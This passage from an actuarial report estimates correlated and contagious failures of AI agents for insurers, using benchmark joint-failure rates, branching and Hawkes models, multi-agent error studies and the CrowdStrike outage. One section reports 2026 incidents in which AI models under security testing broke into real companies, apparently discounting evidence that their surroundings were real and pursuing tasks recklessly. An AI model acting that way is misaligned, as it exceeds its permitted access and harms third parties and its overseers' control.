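Chen compared this rate with three copulas, all fitted to how often pairs of models failed together. A one-factor Gaussian copula with a latent correlation of 0.78 predicted 2.1%, or about seven problems. The second copula was also Gaussian but gave each of the 2,211 pairs its own correlation, and it predicted 2.3%. A Clayton copula, which has tail dependence, predicted 2.6%. All three predictions lie below the confidence interval. (The separately estimated correlations for the second copula did not form a mathematically valid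 matrix. Chen's correction lowered their average from 0.78 to 0.74, which probably makes that copula's shortfall look somewhat larger than it is.)

The shortfall grew with the number of models. Chen drew random subsets of the 67 models and divided the observed joint failure rate by the one-factor prediction. The ratio was 1.0 for two models, because the copula was fitted to pairs, and rose steadily to 2.5 for all 67, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. A common shock would produce this pattern, since it sets a minimum joint failure rate, however many models are included.

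A true floor would require problems that no model of this kind can solve, and testing 67 models cannot establish that such problems exist. If 99% of similar models fail a problem, all 67 would still fail it about half the time. Very hard problems were nonetheless more common in the data than these copulas allow, which matters to an insurer whether or not a true floor exists.

Chen ran the same comparison on other tasks:

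| Task | Models | Tasks scored | All models wrong | 95% interval | Observed rate ÷ one-factor prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 3.0–8.1% | 2.5 |
| Harder mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 (4.4%) | 2.3–7.3% | 8.3 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 2.6–17.6% | 3.1 |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0–3% | – |
| Science, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 (12.7%) | 6.2–22.0% | – |

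The joint failure rate on harder mathematics is lower than in the main test, even though the ratio is 8.3. The ratio is high because the models' latent correlation on those problems was only 0.69, which lowers the predicted rate. Using 0.78 for both tests reduces the ratio to 3.3.

The science result depends on the format of the questions. Both versions used the same graduate-level questions, but the free-response version removed the answer options. Among the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Answer options can hide the fact that no model knows the answer, because some may guess correctly. If 18 models guess independently on a four-option question, the chance that all of them are wrong is only 0.6%, and with 52 models it is practically zero. Insured agents seldom choose from a short list that contains the right answer, so free-response tests are probably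 the better guide to their joint failures. However, the number of models also differed between the versions, and 18 models are more likely than 52 to all fail on the same question.

Chen warns that using the yes-or-no correlation in place of the latent one, the mistake described earlier, greatly inflates the gap between the predicted and observed joint failure rates. On the mathematics problems, the yes-or-no correlation is 0.53 and the latent correlation is 0.78. Putting 0.53 into the formula gives a predicted joint failure rate of 0.16%, and the observed rate is 32 times that. For such a group of models, this mistake alone would lower an insurer's estimate of the joint failure rate by a factor of 13, apart from any effect of the choice of copula.

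### Few events and uncertain grading

The gap between 17 observed problems and about seven predicted ones comes down to ten problems. The confidence intervals account for chance in the selection of problems, but not for faults in the answer key or the grading. Either fault can mark every model wrong at once, which looks exactly like a joint failure. If ten of the 17 were such cases, the joint failure rate would fall to 2.2%, close to the one-factor prediction. (Removing them would lower the prediction too, so some of the gap might remain.)

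The grading may be unreliable. The best single model scored only 83.6% on the mathematics problems, although Chen elsewhere describes the benchmark they come from as saturated, meaning that leading models have nearly mastered it. A program graded the answers by comparing final answers, and such programs can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Chen had already replaced an earlier grading program that misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. A person could probably settle the question in a day by reading the models' answers to the 17 problems.

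The programming test is better protected against this fault because Chen kept only problems for which the grading program accepted a known correct solution. Its ratio was also above 1, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.2, but that result is based on five problems.

A panel of five language models marked the free-response science answers by majority vote, comparing each with a reference answer. Under this rule, all the tested models were wrong on ten of the 79 questions. The number would have been 19 if a correct mark had required all five judges to agree, and three if it had required only one favourable judge. The joint failure rate is therefore between 4% and 24%, depending on how many judges must accept an answer. The judges may also share mistakes with the models they grade. In their leaderboard data, Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models because it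 accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. A reference answer should reduce this problem, though perhaps not remove it.

It would also be more useful for an insurer to know what fraction of the insured agents would get each task wrong, with each model weighted by the number of policies that depend on it, than to know whether every model failed. A year in which 500 of 1,000 agents fail is a disaster for the example portfolio, but it does not count as a joint failure of the whole group. A single strong model that solves a problem also keeps it out of the all-wrong count, even if hardly any customer uses that model. Chen released the results for every model on every problem, so an actuary could calculate the weighted fraction for the test problems without running new tests.

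### From one question to one year

A joint failure rate is the share of test questions that every model gets wrong, so a rate of 5.2% cannot be used as a shock frequency of 5.2% a year. If 5.2% of an agent's 10,000 yearly requests were beyond every model, the agent would get 520 requests wrong each year, and its owner would notice within days and stop using it for that work. Test designers choose hard questions because easy ones do not separate good models from bad. Eckhardt and Lee's theory accounts for the mix of tasks with a "usage distribution", which is how often each input occurs in practice, so a joint failure rate measured on one mix does not apply to another.

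Knight and Leveson converted their tests into time by assuming that the radar would detect something unusual every ten minutes, so a million tests represent about 20 years of use. Their 1,255 coincidences would then be roughly 60 a year. The conversion is simple because all the programs in a voting system read the same radar at the same moment, whereas insured agents work for different companies and receive different tasks.

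Suppose one kind of forged invoice deceives every model, and each payment of one leads to a claim. If the forgeries turn up at random, once in every million requests, an agent with 10,000 requests a year has about a 1% chance of receiving one. About ten of the 1,000 agents in the example portfolio then fail this way each year, independently, so pooling works. Suppose instead that the forgeries appear in only one year out of 100, when a criminal group sends one to every company. Each agent still has a 1% yearly chance of failure, but all 1,000 now fail together. A laboratory test gives the same result in both cases, because every model accepts the forged invoice.

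Models that share a weakness therefore produce a common shock only if the task that exposes it reaches many companies in the same period. For a shock of this kind, the share hit is roughly

s = (share of companies that receive the task) × (share of agents that get it wrong) × (chance that the mistake causes a loss)

If a forgery reaches 80% of companies, deceives 60% of the agents that receive it, and gets past human checks 50% of the time, s is 24%, or 240 of the 1,000 companies. Overlap tests can supply the 60%. The 80% depends on how fraudsters, markets or software updates reach companies, and the 50% depends on each customer's controls. The shock frequency π is the yearly probability that such a shock occurs.

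Dated records of real requests could provide some of the missing evidence. If many customers kept them, an insurer could see which unusual tasks arrive at many companies in the same weeks and then run those tasks on all the models in its portfolio.

Overlap tests help estimate only one of the four quantities, the share hit, and only the part of it that depends on the models. They mainly show how far a shock could extend beyond one provider's customers. In the earlier example with four providers of equal size, an insurer that assumed unrelated weaknesses would plan for 250 failures from a forged document. If the document deceived 38% of all agents, the proportion that shared one mistake in the coding experiment, there would be 380. The tests do not measure shock frequency, because researchers decide how often a hard task appears, or the loss per failure, because a wrong answer in a test causes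 no financial loss. They also do not measure the spread factor, because each model works alone and cannot pass its mistake to another.

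## Experiments and simulations of failures that spread between systems

A faulty update can reach AI agents that have no dealings with each other. A failure can also spread from one agent to another, as in the earlier example of a supplier's agent that accepts a purchasing agent's mistaken order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a cascading reliability failure, in which one agent makes an error and another accepts it as valid input. The insurer's loss then depends on who does business with whom. Cutting the link between two agents stops errors from passing between them but doesn't protect them from a faulty update that both receive. Failures also take time to spread between agents, so somebody may notice and interrupt them.

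Shared weaknesses can make contagion worse. If both agents run on the same model, they probably have the same blind spots, so the supplier's agent is less likely to question the order.

### The branching model

In the simplest model of contagion, each failure directly causes R further failures on average, where R is the spread factor, and each of those causes R more. If R is below 1, one initial failure leads to an expected total, counting itself, of

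1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total is 2 failures for R = 0.5, 5 for R = 0.8 and 10 for R = 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a chain can grow until no systems are left to fail.

A small error in R changes the total number of failures much more when R is close to 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the total from 2 to 2.2, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the total from 10 to 20. Suppose an insurer traces 100 failures and finds that earlier failures caused 80 of them. The estimate of R is 0.8, with a standard error of about √(0.8/100), or 0.09. Within one standard error of that estimate, the total ranges from 3.5 to 9 failures. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 8,000 traced failures.

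Contagion also makes bad years worse even when the average number of failures stays the same. In the table, the example portfolio always has 20 expected failures a year, and only the number that start on their own varies.

| R | Failures that start on their own | Standard deviation of yearly loss | One-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.4 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8.9 | 51 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 22 | 130 |
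| 0.9 | 2 | 45 | 290 |

With R = 0.9, about one year in seven passes without any failure, but the one-in-200-year loss is nine times what it would be without contagion. (The calculation assumes that a chain never runs short of working agents. With only 1,000 agents the larger figures would be lower, especially the last.)

### Adding time and connections

The branching model gives the size of a chain but not its speed. A self-exciting or Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971, adds the timing. The failure rate at time t is

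λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

where μ is the background rate, the sum runs over all earlier failures at times tᵢ, and φ describes how much a past failure raises the rate after a given delay. The area under φ is R, and the long-run rate is μ/(1 − R). With R = 0.5, the example portfolio has a background rate of ten failures a year. If the effect of a failure fades exponentially with an average delay of one day, each failure briefly raises the rate to about 19 times the background. Fitting φ takes the date of every failure, and preferably the hour.

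A network model adds the connections between systems by replacing the single number R with a matrix K, whose entries give the average number of failures that one kind of system directly causes in another. The expected totals are I + K + K² + …, where I is the identity matrix.

Averaging R over all agents can understate how far failures spread. Suppose ten of the 1,000 agents are hubs that run large ordering platforms, and each hub failure causes 20 failures among ordinary agents. An ordinary failure has a 5% chance of disabling a hub and causes no other failures. The average R is only 0.25, which would give a total of 1.3 failures per initial failure. But each ordinary failure causes an average of 0.05 hub failures, which cause 0.05 × 20 = 1 further ordinary failure, so the expected total has no limit. Multiplying the average number of connections by the chance that a failure crosses one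 also understates the spread when a few agents have most of the connections.

### How often agents pass on an error

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared shared errors with errors that start at one agent. They arranged agents in six ways, including a chain, a debate, a vote and a mesh, and tested each arrangement with three open Qwen models. The agents answered questions that require facts from several documents. The researchers gave the same false information either to every agent that received the shared input or to a single agent. Averaged over the six arrangements, the shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, and the single-agent error lowered it by about 2 to 4.

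Most errors planted at one agent therefore did not change the outcome. The largest model had the highest accuracy without planted errors but still lost 21 to 33 points when all agents received the error. The loss also depended on how the agents were arranged. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh but only from 34% to 28% in an arrangement with rounds of feedback. These low starting accuracies probably make contagion look weaker than it is, because a planted error can't lower accuracy on a question that the agents would have answered wrongly anyway.

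Yu and colleagues then measured how each agent responds to errors in its input and combined the measurements along the workflow, using a finite version of the matrix sum above. The predictions ranked the test conditions well, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, against 0.47 for a direct regression from the planted error to the final output. They predicted the size of the effect less well, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. An insurer could use such a method to decide which customers' systems are more prone to contagion, but it would need to know the size of the effect to set a premium.

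Chains of agents sometimes remove errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. In the chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 at the first agent to 0.27 at the last. Of the individual claims tracked from one agent to the next, the receiving agent corrected or weakened 54.6%, made 7.3% worse, and deleted or wrongly corrected 15.2%, which leaves about 23% unchanged. The agents also lost some true statements, and factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9%.

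The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3 third. The improvement along the chain may therefore come from LLaMA-3 making fewer unsupported claims in general, rather than from agents correcting each other. A single model that revised its own answer reached only 0.37. This would fit the idea that different models catch each other's errors, but the difference could also come from LLaMA-3 making fewer unsupported claims.

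Even a reliable pass-on rate is only one part of R:

R = (agents that receive the error) × (chance that each accepts it) × (chance that this leads to an insured failure)

Suppose a receiving agent keeps or worsens 30% of errors, roughly as in these chains, and 20% of accepted errors lead to a claim. If a failing agent sends its output to five others, R is 0.3 and the expected total is 1.4 failures. If it sends the output to 15 others, R is 0.9 and the expected total is 10, even though the laboratory result is the same. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) measures the fraction of all agents that have adopted one seeded error at each round of messages. This is closer to what an insurer needs, but it still counts adopted errors rather than losses.

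### What stops an error on the way

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs of agent systems from the original fault to the visible symptom, and finds a median of five recorded steps between them. In principle, each step is a chance to catch the fault. In 90% of the runs of one system, Magentic-One, evidence against the error was present but the agents did not use it. Its coordinating agent flagged a problem in 41% of runs, but no effective response followed. Because all 95 runs failed, they cannot be used to estimate how often agents catch errors in time.

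Repairs can work if they reach the right agent. Yu and colleagues disabled some agents' functions, which lowered accuracy from 32% to about 17%, and then restored one agent's original instructions. When they chose that agent using their model of how errors spread, accuracy rose back to 31%. In a separate test without planted errors, giving retrieved documents to one chosen agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 points and used 16% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). This result shows that better evidence helps an agent team in general, but it is weaker support for the idea that documents would stop a planted error.

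A checkpoint that halves the chance of accepting an error also halves R, the average number of further failures each failure causes. This would cut the expected total from 10 failures to 1.8 at R = 0.9, but only from 1.4 to 1.2 at R = 0.3. Insurers therefore have the most reason to demand such checks from customers whose agents send output to many other agents.

### A financial market with feedback

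Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, use a formula of the same shape for financial markets. In their model, AI traders share part of their errors and so tend to buy and sell together. Their trades move prices, and prices feed back into the true value of the asset, for example by changing how easily a company can borrow. Extreme losses grow by a factor of

M = 1/(1 − r), where r = φρβ/λ′

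Here φ is the share of investors that use AI, ρ is the correlation between their signals, β is the strength of the feedback from price to value, and λ′ is how far an order moves the price. The quantity r resembles the spread factor, but it multiplies gaps between price and value instead of counting failures.

In Meng and Chen's model, r grows faster than AI adoption because λ′ falls as more investors use AI. Without feedback, r is zero, so correlated trading makes prices more volatile but produces no multiplier. The model assumes both the shared errors and the feedback, and its exact formula also assumes that traders and market makers follow linear rules. Meng and Chen acknowledge that any model with a feedback loop will produce a multiplier of this form.

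Meng and Chen calibrate the multiplier by setting φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28. They arrive at an r between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. They consider β the least directly identified parameter, because their method cannot separate feedback from rational learning or common shocks. They also analysed 99.5 million holdings reported by US investment managers, and found that the average similarity between portfolios rose from 0.089 to 0.100 after late 2016, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. This is evidence of a modest convergence in what managers hold, but it does not show whether one manager's loss causes another's.

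The paper also simulates 500 institutions over about 20 years. The largest fall in price was 13.8% with 10% AI adoption and a signal correlation of 0.3, and 39.8% with 90% adoption and a correlation of 0.7. The simulated traders have the same shared errors and feedback as the equations, so the agreement between the simulation and the equations tests the algebra more than it tests how real markets behave. In another run, adoption started at 10% and levelled off near 40%, below the 70% used in the loss estimate. The equations imply that slowing trades slightly reduces risk, but in the simulation it made extreme losses worse because fast AI traders withdrew and slower ones could not replace them.

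### A simulated market for AI insurance

The simulation in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* is closer to the example portfolio. It covers 300 firms over 300 days and uses a language model to decide for each firm whether to use AI and whether to insure it. It calculates financial losses by applying fixed formulas to the mistakes an AI agent made while attempting 68,058 office tasks in an isolated workspace.

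Panic spreads between the simulated firms, but AI failures do not. Each firm has about 16 neighbours, whose bad experiences make it more cautious about AI. With insurance available, total panic over the simulation was 82% lower, and the average number of bankruptcies fell from 4.33 to 1.33. Insurance was largely bound to reduce panic, because the panic formula includes a fixed reduction for insured firms and another for firms that receive a claim payment. The fall in bankruptcies depends on how firms make decisions. When the researchers replaced the language model with fixed rules, the insured market had 4.67 bankruptcies, slightly more than the 4.33 in the original market without insurance.

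The insurers collected $7.8 million in premiums and paid $4.7 million in claims. This surplus does not show that they could survive a shared failure, because no event in the simulation raises losses for all users of one AI vendor at once. The paper suggests testing such a shock in future work. An insurer could add a vendor-wide shock and failures that spread from firm to firm, both of which the simulation lacks, but it would have to choose π, s and R itself. The results would depend on those values and could not show whether they were accurate.

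### Why yearly totals cannot reveal contagion

An insurer may be unable to estimate R from how much its yearly claim totals vary. In 1943 the mathematician William Feller showed that true contagion can give exactly the same distribution of counts as a failure rate that differs between years or between policyholders.

Two versions of the example portfolio can have the same distribution of yearly failures, a negative binomial with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 8.9. In the first version, no agent affects another, and the expected number of failures varies from year to year, following a gamma distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 7.7. In the second, failures are contagious. The portfolio starts every year with a rate of about 9.2 failures a year, and each failure adds about 1.4 to that rate until the year ends. Because the distributions are identical, no one could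 identify the version from yearly totals alone, even with a thousand years of them. However, cutting all links between the agents would reduce the expected number of failures from 20 to about 9 in the second version and have no effect in the first.

An actuary can often tell these two versions apart by the dates of the failures. Under contagion, two thirds of the failures fall in the second half of the year on average, while a shared rate spreads them evenly. The exception is when the failure rate, including what past failures add to it, fades over time in one particular way. Contagion then matches the shared-rate version in both dates and counts (a Pólya process). A fast common cause is a more practical problem. A faulty update that reaches customers over three days produces a burst of failures, and an actuary could easily fit a Hawkes model to it and report a high R.

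Records of who sent what to whom are better evidence. If agents linked to a failed one fail more often in the following days than unlinked agents that run on the same model, contagion is the more likely explanation. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly uses message logs to estimate a receiving agent's risk of error separately for correct and incorrect senders. This comparison can still be misleading, because a hard task can make both agents fail independently. *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (2026) proposes a design that helps, in which agents answer alone, then see each other's reasoning and revise. An agent that was wrong from the start made its own mistake, while one that changes a right answer to a wrong one probably picked up the error from another. Planting errors at random, as Yu and colleagues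 did, gives the clearest evidence, though only about the errors planted.

A failure may not have a single cause, even when the trace is complete. In 26 of the 95 runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a second, independent fault contributed. Counting all 26 as passed-on failures would overstate R, and leaving them all out would understate it.

The experiments mainly help to estimate one of the four quantities, the spread factor, and specifically the chance that an agent accepts another agent's error. The number of agents that receive the error has to come from customers' own logs and contracts. Like the overlap tests, the experiments do not help to estimate the shock frequency or the loss per failure. They do not give the share hit either, because they measure the drop in a team's accuracy rather than the fraction of insured companies that fail.

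## Records of outages, incidents and claims

Unlike laboratory tests, real failures have dates, victims and costs. As of late 2026, an actuary can look for them in insurers' claims, public databases of AI incidents, lawsuits, and technology providers' outage logs.

### What the records contain

The insurer Allianz Commercial published *Artificial intelligence: loss scenarios and claims developments* in November 2026. According to the press release (LiveNews.co.nz, *Allianz*, 2026), AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers based on claims data, although businesses ranked it second among their risks that year. Part of the gap comes from labelling, because insurers may record a loss that involves AI under cyber, product liability, crime, or directors' and officers' liability, which covers executives against lawsuits over their decisions. *Underwriting the Agent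 Economy* adds professional and general liability to the list of policies that cover AI losses without naming or pricing them.

Most insurers are not yet set up to track AI claims, according to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026). Better labels would solve only part of the problem. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large "grey area" of incidents in which AI probably played a role but nobody can prove it.

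Allianz sorts AI losses into four categories. In a direct loss, the AI system causes the harm. In a related loss, AI plays a part but the harm has a wider cause, such as executives who exaggerated what their AI could do. In an accelerated loss, AI helps a criminal. In a dependency loss, something else breaks down and reliance on AI makes the damage worse. Direct losses are the closest match to the failures in the example portfolio, and including the others would distort the count. Hinton quotes an FBI figure that Americans lost $893 million to AI-related cybercrime in 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how often a company's own agent fails.

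Dependence on AI can increase the loss from an outage. In one case Allianz handled, a cyber-related outage stopped a large retailer's supply chain platform, where the retailer used AI for forecasting, inventory and warehouse work. Distribution centres went back to paper, picked the wrong products and fell behind. Allianz's Michael Daum thinks that dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did, but an actuary searching the claims for faulty AI would miss this case.

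Some losses never become claims. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) mentions that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet. Where insurers exclude AI losses from their policies, those losses will also be missing from future claims records.

Public incident databases cover more events but have no measure of exposure. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which Allianz cites, counted 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. The count rose 48% in 2025, while business spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300%, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Recorded incidents per dollar of that spending therefore fell by more than 60%. AI may have become more reliable, but reporters may also have lost interest in mishaps that no longer seemed new.

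Lawsuits are easier to count, but many have little to do with malfunctions. US investors filed 22 securities class actions related to AI in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. Many such suits concern what executives told investors about AI. Artists and media companies had filed 115 intellectual property suits against AI developers by mid-2026. An insurer that covers wrong payments by AI purchasing agents could learn very little from either group of suits.

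### The CrowdStrike outage as a measured shock

The best-measured recent common shock came from a faulty security update and did not involve AI. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an automatic update to Falcon, a program that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. A coding flaw in the update crashed the computers, according to Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024). The update disabled about 8.5 million devices, according to Cueto, and airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights.

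CrowdStrike sent the same faulty file to all the affected computers, and no computer infected another, so the failures fit the common shock model better than the branching model. Companies without the software could still suffer losses if a supplier had it. Those losses would count towards a spread factor, but the published estimates do not separate them well enough to calculate one.

CrowdStrike released a fix within about an hour, but recovery took much longer, especially for companies that relied on physical computers. On 25 July, six days after the update, CrowdStrike's chief executive wrote that most affected machines were back online (ITPro, *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*). An estimate of loss per failure based on the time to a fix would have been far too low.

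The share of companies hit by the CrowdStrike outage depends on which companies the actuary counts as exposed. Guy Carpenter estimates that the outage affected less than 1% of the world's companies with cyber insurance. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) found that it affected 125 (25%) of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to Firstpost, 298 of the 500 were CrowdStrike customers. If all 125 affected companies were among them, the outage hit 42% of those customers.

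The last figure is closest to s, because companies that did not use the software were not directly exposed. To apply it to a portfolio, an insurer would multiply it by the share of its customers who use the faulty product. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attributes over 80% of AI deployments to three model providers, or about 27% each if they are equal in size. If a faulty release from one of them disabled 42% of the agents using it, the example portfolio would lose about 11% of its agents, or 110.

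The share of companies hit by the outage varied widely by industry. It hit all six airlines in the Fortune 500, about three quarters of the banks and health companies, and 43% of retailers and wholesalers. Parametrix puts manufacturers' total loss at $36 million and their average loss at $6 million, which implies that the outage hit about six of the 130 manufacturers, or 5%. An insurer with many airlines would therefore have estimated a much higher share than one with many factories.

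Parametrix's total of $5.4 billion, spread over 125 companies, gives a loss per failure of about $43 million. (Its press release gives a weighted average of $44 million "per Fortune 500 company", which must mean per affected company, since dividing by all 500 gives only $11 million.) The average airline lost $143 million, but losses probably varied widely between airlines. Delta's chief executive put the airline's cost at $500 million, according to Claims Journal's *Billions in Damages From CrowdStrike Outage to Go Uninsured* (2024). That would be well over half of the $860 million that Parametrix had estimated for all six airlines a week earlier. Either the other five lost about $72 million each on average, or the earlier total was too low.

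### Why the loss estimates differ

Several firms published estimates within two weeks of the CrowdStrike outage. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to pay no more than 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses. The cyber risk modelling company CyberCube estimated the insured loss worldwide. *Coalition puts CrowdStrike industry loss at $960mn or under* (Day, 2024) reports the insurer Coalition's estimate of the insured loss for US policyholders. Digital Watch's summary of *Financial Times* reporting gives a figure for total damage.

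| Source of estimate | Amount | Losses counted |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch | about $15 billion | Total damage, mostly uninsured |
| Parametrix | $5.4 billion | Direct losses of the Fortune 500, except Microsoft |
| Guidewire Cyence, quoted by Guy Carpenter | $1–3 billion | Economic losses |
| Parametrix | $0.54–1.08 billion | Insured part of the Fortune 500's losses |
| CyberCube | $0.4–1.5 billion | Insured losses worldwide, standalone cyber policies |
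| Guy Carpenter | $0.3–1 billion | Insured losses worldwide, business interruption only |
| Coalition, reported by Day | up to $0.96 billion | Insured losses of US policyholders |

Much of the variation comes from differences in what each firm counted. CyberCube's range includes CrowdStrike's own insurance, and leaving that out lowers it to between $372 million and $1.4 billion. Definitions don't explain all of the variation, because Guidewire's range for economic losses lies entirely below Parametrix's figure for the Fortune 500 alone.

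Loss estimates also depend on assumptions about policy terms. Coalition's estimate falls below $300 million on more favourable assumptions. Cyber policies usually cover business interruption only after a waiting period, which Guy Carpenter puts at four to 12 hours, and some limit or omit cover for accidental system failures. If a company loses $1 million an hour and its policy pays only for the hours after the first eight, a ten-hour outage leads to a $2 million claim and a 20-hour outage leads to a $12 million claim. Small differences in assumed recovery times can therefore produce large differences in estimated insured losses.

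The overlap between the estimates of insured losses is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Guy Carpenter's range depends partly on other firms' models. Guy Carpenter took events from the catalogues of commercial cyber models, adjusted their size and duration to resemble the outage, and calculated the loss from the adjusted events. At that stage, nobody had a full set of settled claims.

CyberCube's *Five lessons from the CrowdStrike outage* predicted that the claims would give insurers a chance to learn. A year later, industry sources called the financial effects negligible, according to Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*. Total damage was about $15 billion and insured losses were between $0.3 billion and $1.5 billion, so claims would show only 2% to 10% of the cost. An actuary modelling AI failures should estimate the full loss first and then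 apply the policy terms. Starting from past payments would leave out most of the loss that could be covered if an outage lasted longer or a policy had a shorter waiting period.

### Why one outage does not give a frequency

The CrowdStrike data show fairly precisely what share one update hit, but almost nothing about how often such updates occur. CyberCube thought the outage might be the largest insured loss in 20 years of cyber insurance. One event in 20 years suggests a shock frequency of 5% a year, but the 95% bounds are about 0.3% and 22% by the method used earlier for small counts. The example portfolio needs 12 units of capital at the lower bound and about 500 at the upper.

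Even the count of one depends partly on which events are included. Guy Carpenter lists five mid-size cyber events between May 2023 and July 2024, which would be about four a year. With only five events, the 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 9.3 a year. The period also starts with the first event on the list, which raises the apparent rate. Four of the five were criminal attacks, so this rate doesn't measure how often a vendor ships a disastrous update.

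The danger also varies between products. Guy Carpenter points out that most vendors lack the deep access Falcon had to the computers it protected, and so could not cause the same damage. Parametrix warns insurers against relying on the Falcon outage alone to model cloud failures, and the warning probably applies to hosted AI models too. A provider can restore an earlier version of its model for every customer at once, without repairing millions of computers. But restoring the model does not recover wrong payments that agents have already made, and unlike a crashed computer, an agent that makes plausible mistakes may run for weeks before anyone notices.

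### Outages at AI providers

AI providers have outages too, and their status pages record the times. On 10 June 2025, OpenAI's services were disrupted for more than ten hours. In its incident report, OpenAI attributed the disruption to a routine operating system update that cut many of its servers off from the network. At the worst point, about a third of ChatGPT requests and a quarter of requests from other companies' software failed.

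On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, made ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude unreachable for many users at the same time. Cloudflare reported that the main disruption lasted about three hours and full recovery took almost six. A customer who had bought Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost access to both.

Neither outage directly shows what share of customers were affected. If a quarter of requests fail, the share could be anywhere from none, if every customer gets through by trying again, to all, if every customer has an agent that stops halfway through a task. Claims would not show the share either, because a three-hour outage ends before most waiting periods do. An insurer could find out by asking its customers after each outage whether their agents stopped, for how long, and at what cost.

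More monitoring would improve estimates of ordinary outages faster than estimates of joint outages across providers. Parametrix says it has more than 54 billion data points on the performance of cloud services, but these may include very few occasions when two large providers failed together. Lopez and Nkameni faced this problem in their cloud model, so they chose a plausible set of correlations between providers, guided by a Lloyd's report from 2018. They state that these correlations should not be read as empirical estimates.

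### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026, models from three developers entered real companies' systems during security tests. Hinton says the Allianz report mentions such cases. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. It explains that testers had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). Meta and Google each confirmed a similar case (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

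The incidents at all three developers are better treated as an example of a failure rate that changes from year to year than as a measured common shock across providers. The reason for the change is fairly clear, because models became much better at hacking in 2026 and developers tested that ability. If each developer had a 10% chance of such an incident in a given year, and the chances were independent, all three would have one in the same year only once in 1,000 years. If the chance rose to 80% at each developer, all three would have one in about half of such years, without sharing any fault.

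Similar testing practice has the most direct support as an explanation, at least for Anthropic's cases, because its models could not have reached a real company without the open connection. Anthropic also blamed the models, judging that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Models from other developers may have the same tendency, since developers train them in similar ways. Running all the models in one properly sealed test, with the same clues that the surroundings are real, would help to separate the two explanations.

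Incidents could appear clustered in time partly because of how they are reported. The first disclosure gave every other developer a reason to search its old test logs, so incidents from different months could become public within weeks of each other. Developers that ran no such tests, or never searched their logs, have nothing to report. An actuary would need the date of each incident and the number of comparable tests that ended without an incident.

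These cases weaken the assumption that a shock affects only one provider's customers, but they are a poor guide to the shock frequency for ordinary business agents, which nobody instructs to break into computers. They also show how an AI loss can be misclassified. If one of the companies had made a claim before the developer came forward, its insurer would probably have recorded an ordinary hacking incident.

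### What happens when nobody links the claims

If one misconfiguration led to all four of Anthropic's incidents, they are one shock with four failures. A database that lists them separately, without recording their common cause, makes them look like four independent failures.

Zeller and Scherer (2024), in *Is accumulation risk in cyber methodically underestimated?*, calculated how estimates of accumulation risk change when an insurer fails to link claims that share a cause. In their model, each event hits one or more companies, and the insurer correctly links each resulting claim to the shared event with probability p. If an event hits five companies and the insurer links only three of the claims to it, the insurer records one event with three victims and two unrelated incidents.

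If an insurer records every claim but fails to link some of them to the shared event that caused them, its estimate of each company's claim rate stays correct, and so does the price of each policy, but it underestimates how often companies fail together. It recognises a joint failure of two companies only when it links both claims, which happens with probability p² if each claim is linked independently with probability p. An insurer that links half of the claims from shared events therefore detects only a quarter of the joint failures between any two companies.

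In one numerical example, an insurer covers ten companies. Events that hit exactly one company occur once a year on average, as do events that hit exactly two, and so on up to all ten. The expected number of claims is therefore 55 a year (1 + 2 + ... + 10).

| Claims from shared events that the insurer links | Expected claims per year | Claims exceeded once in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
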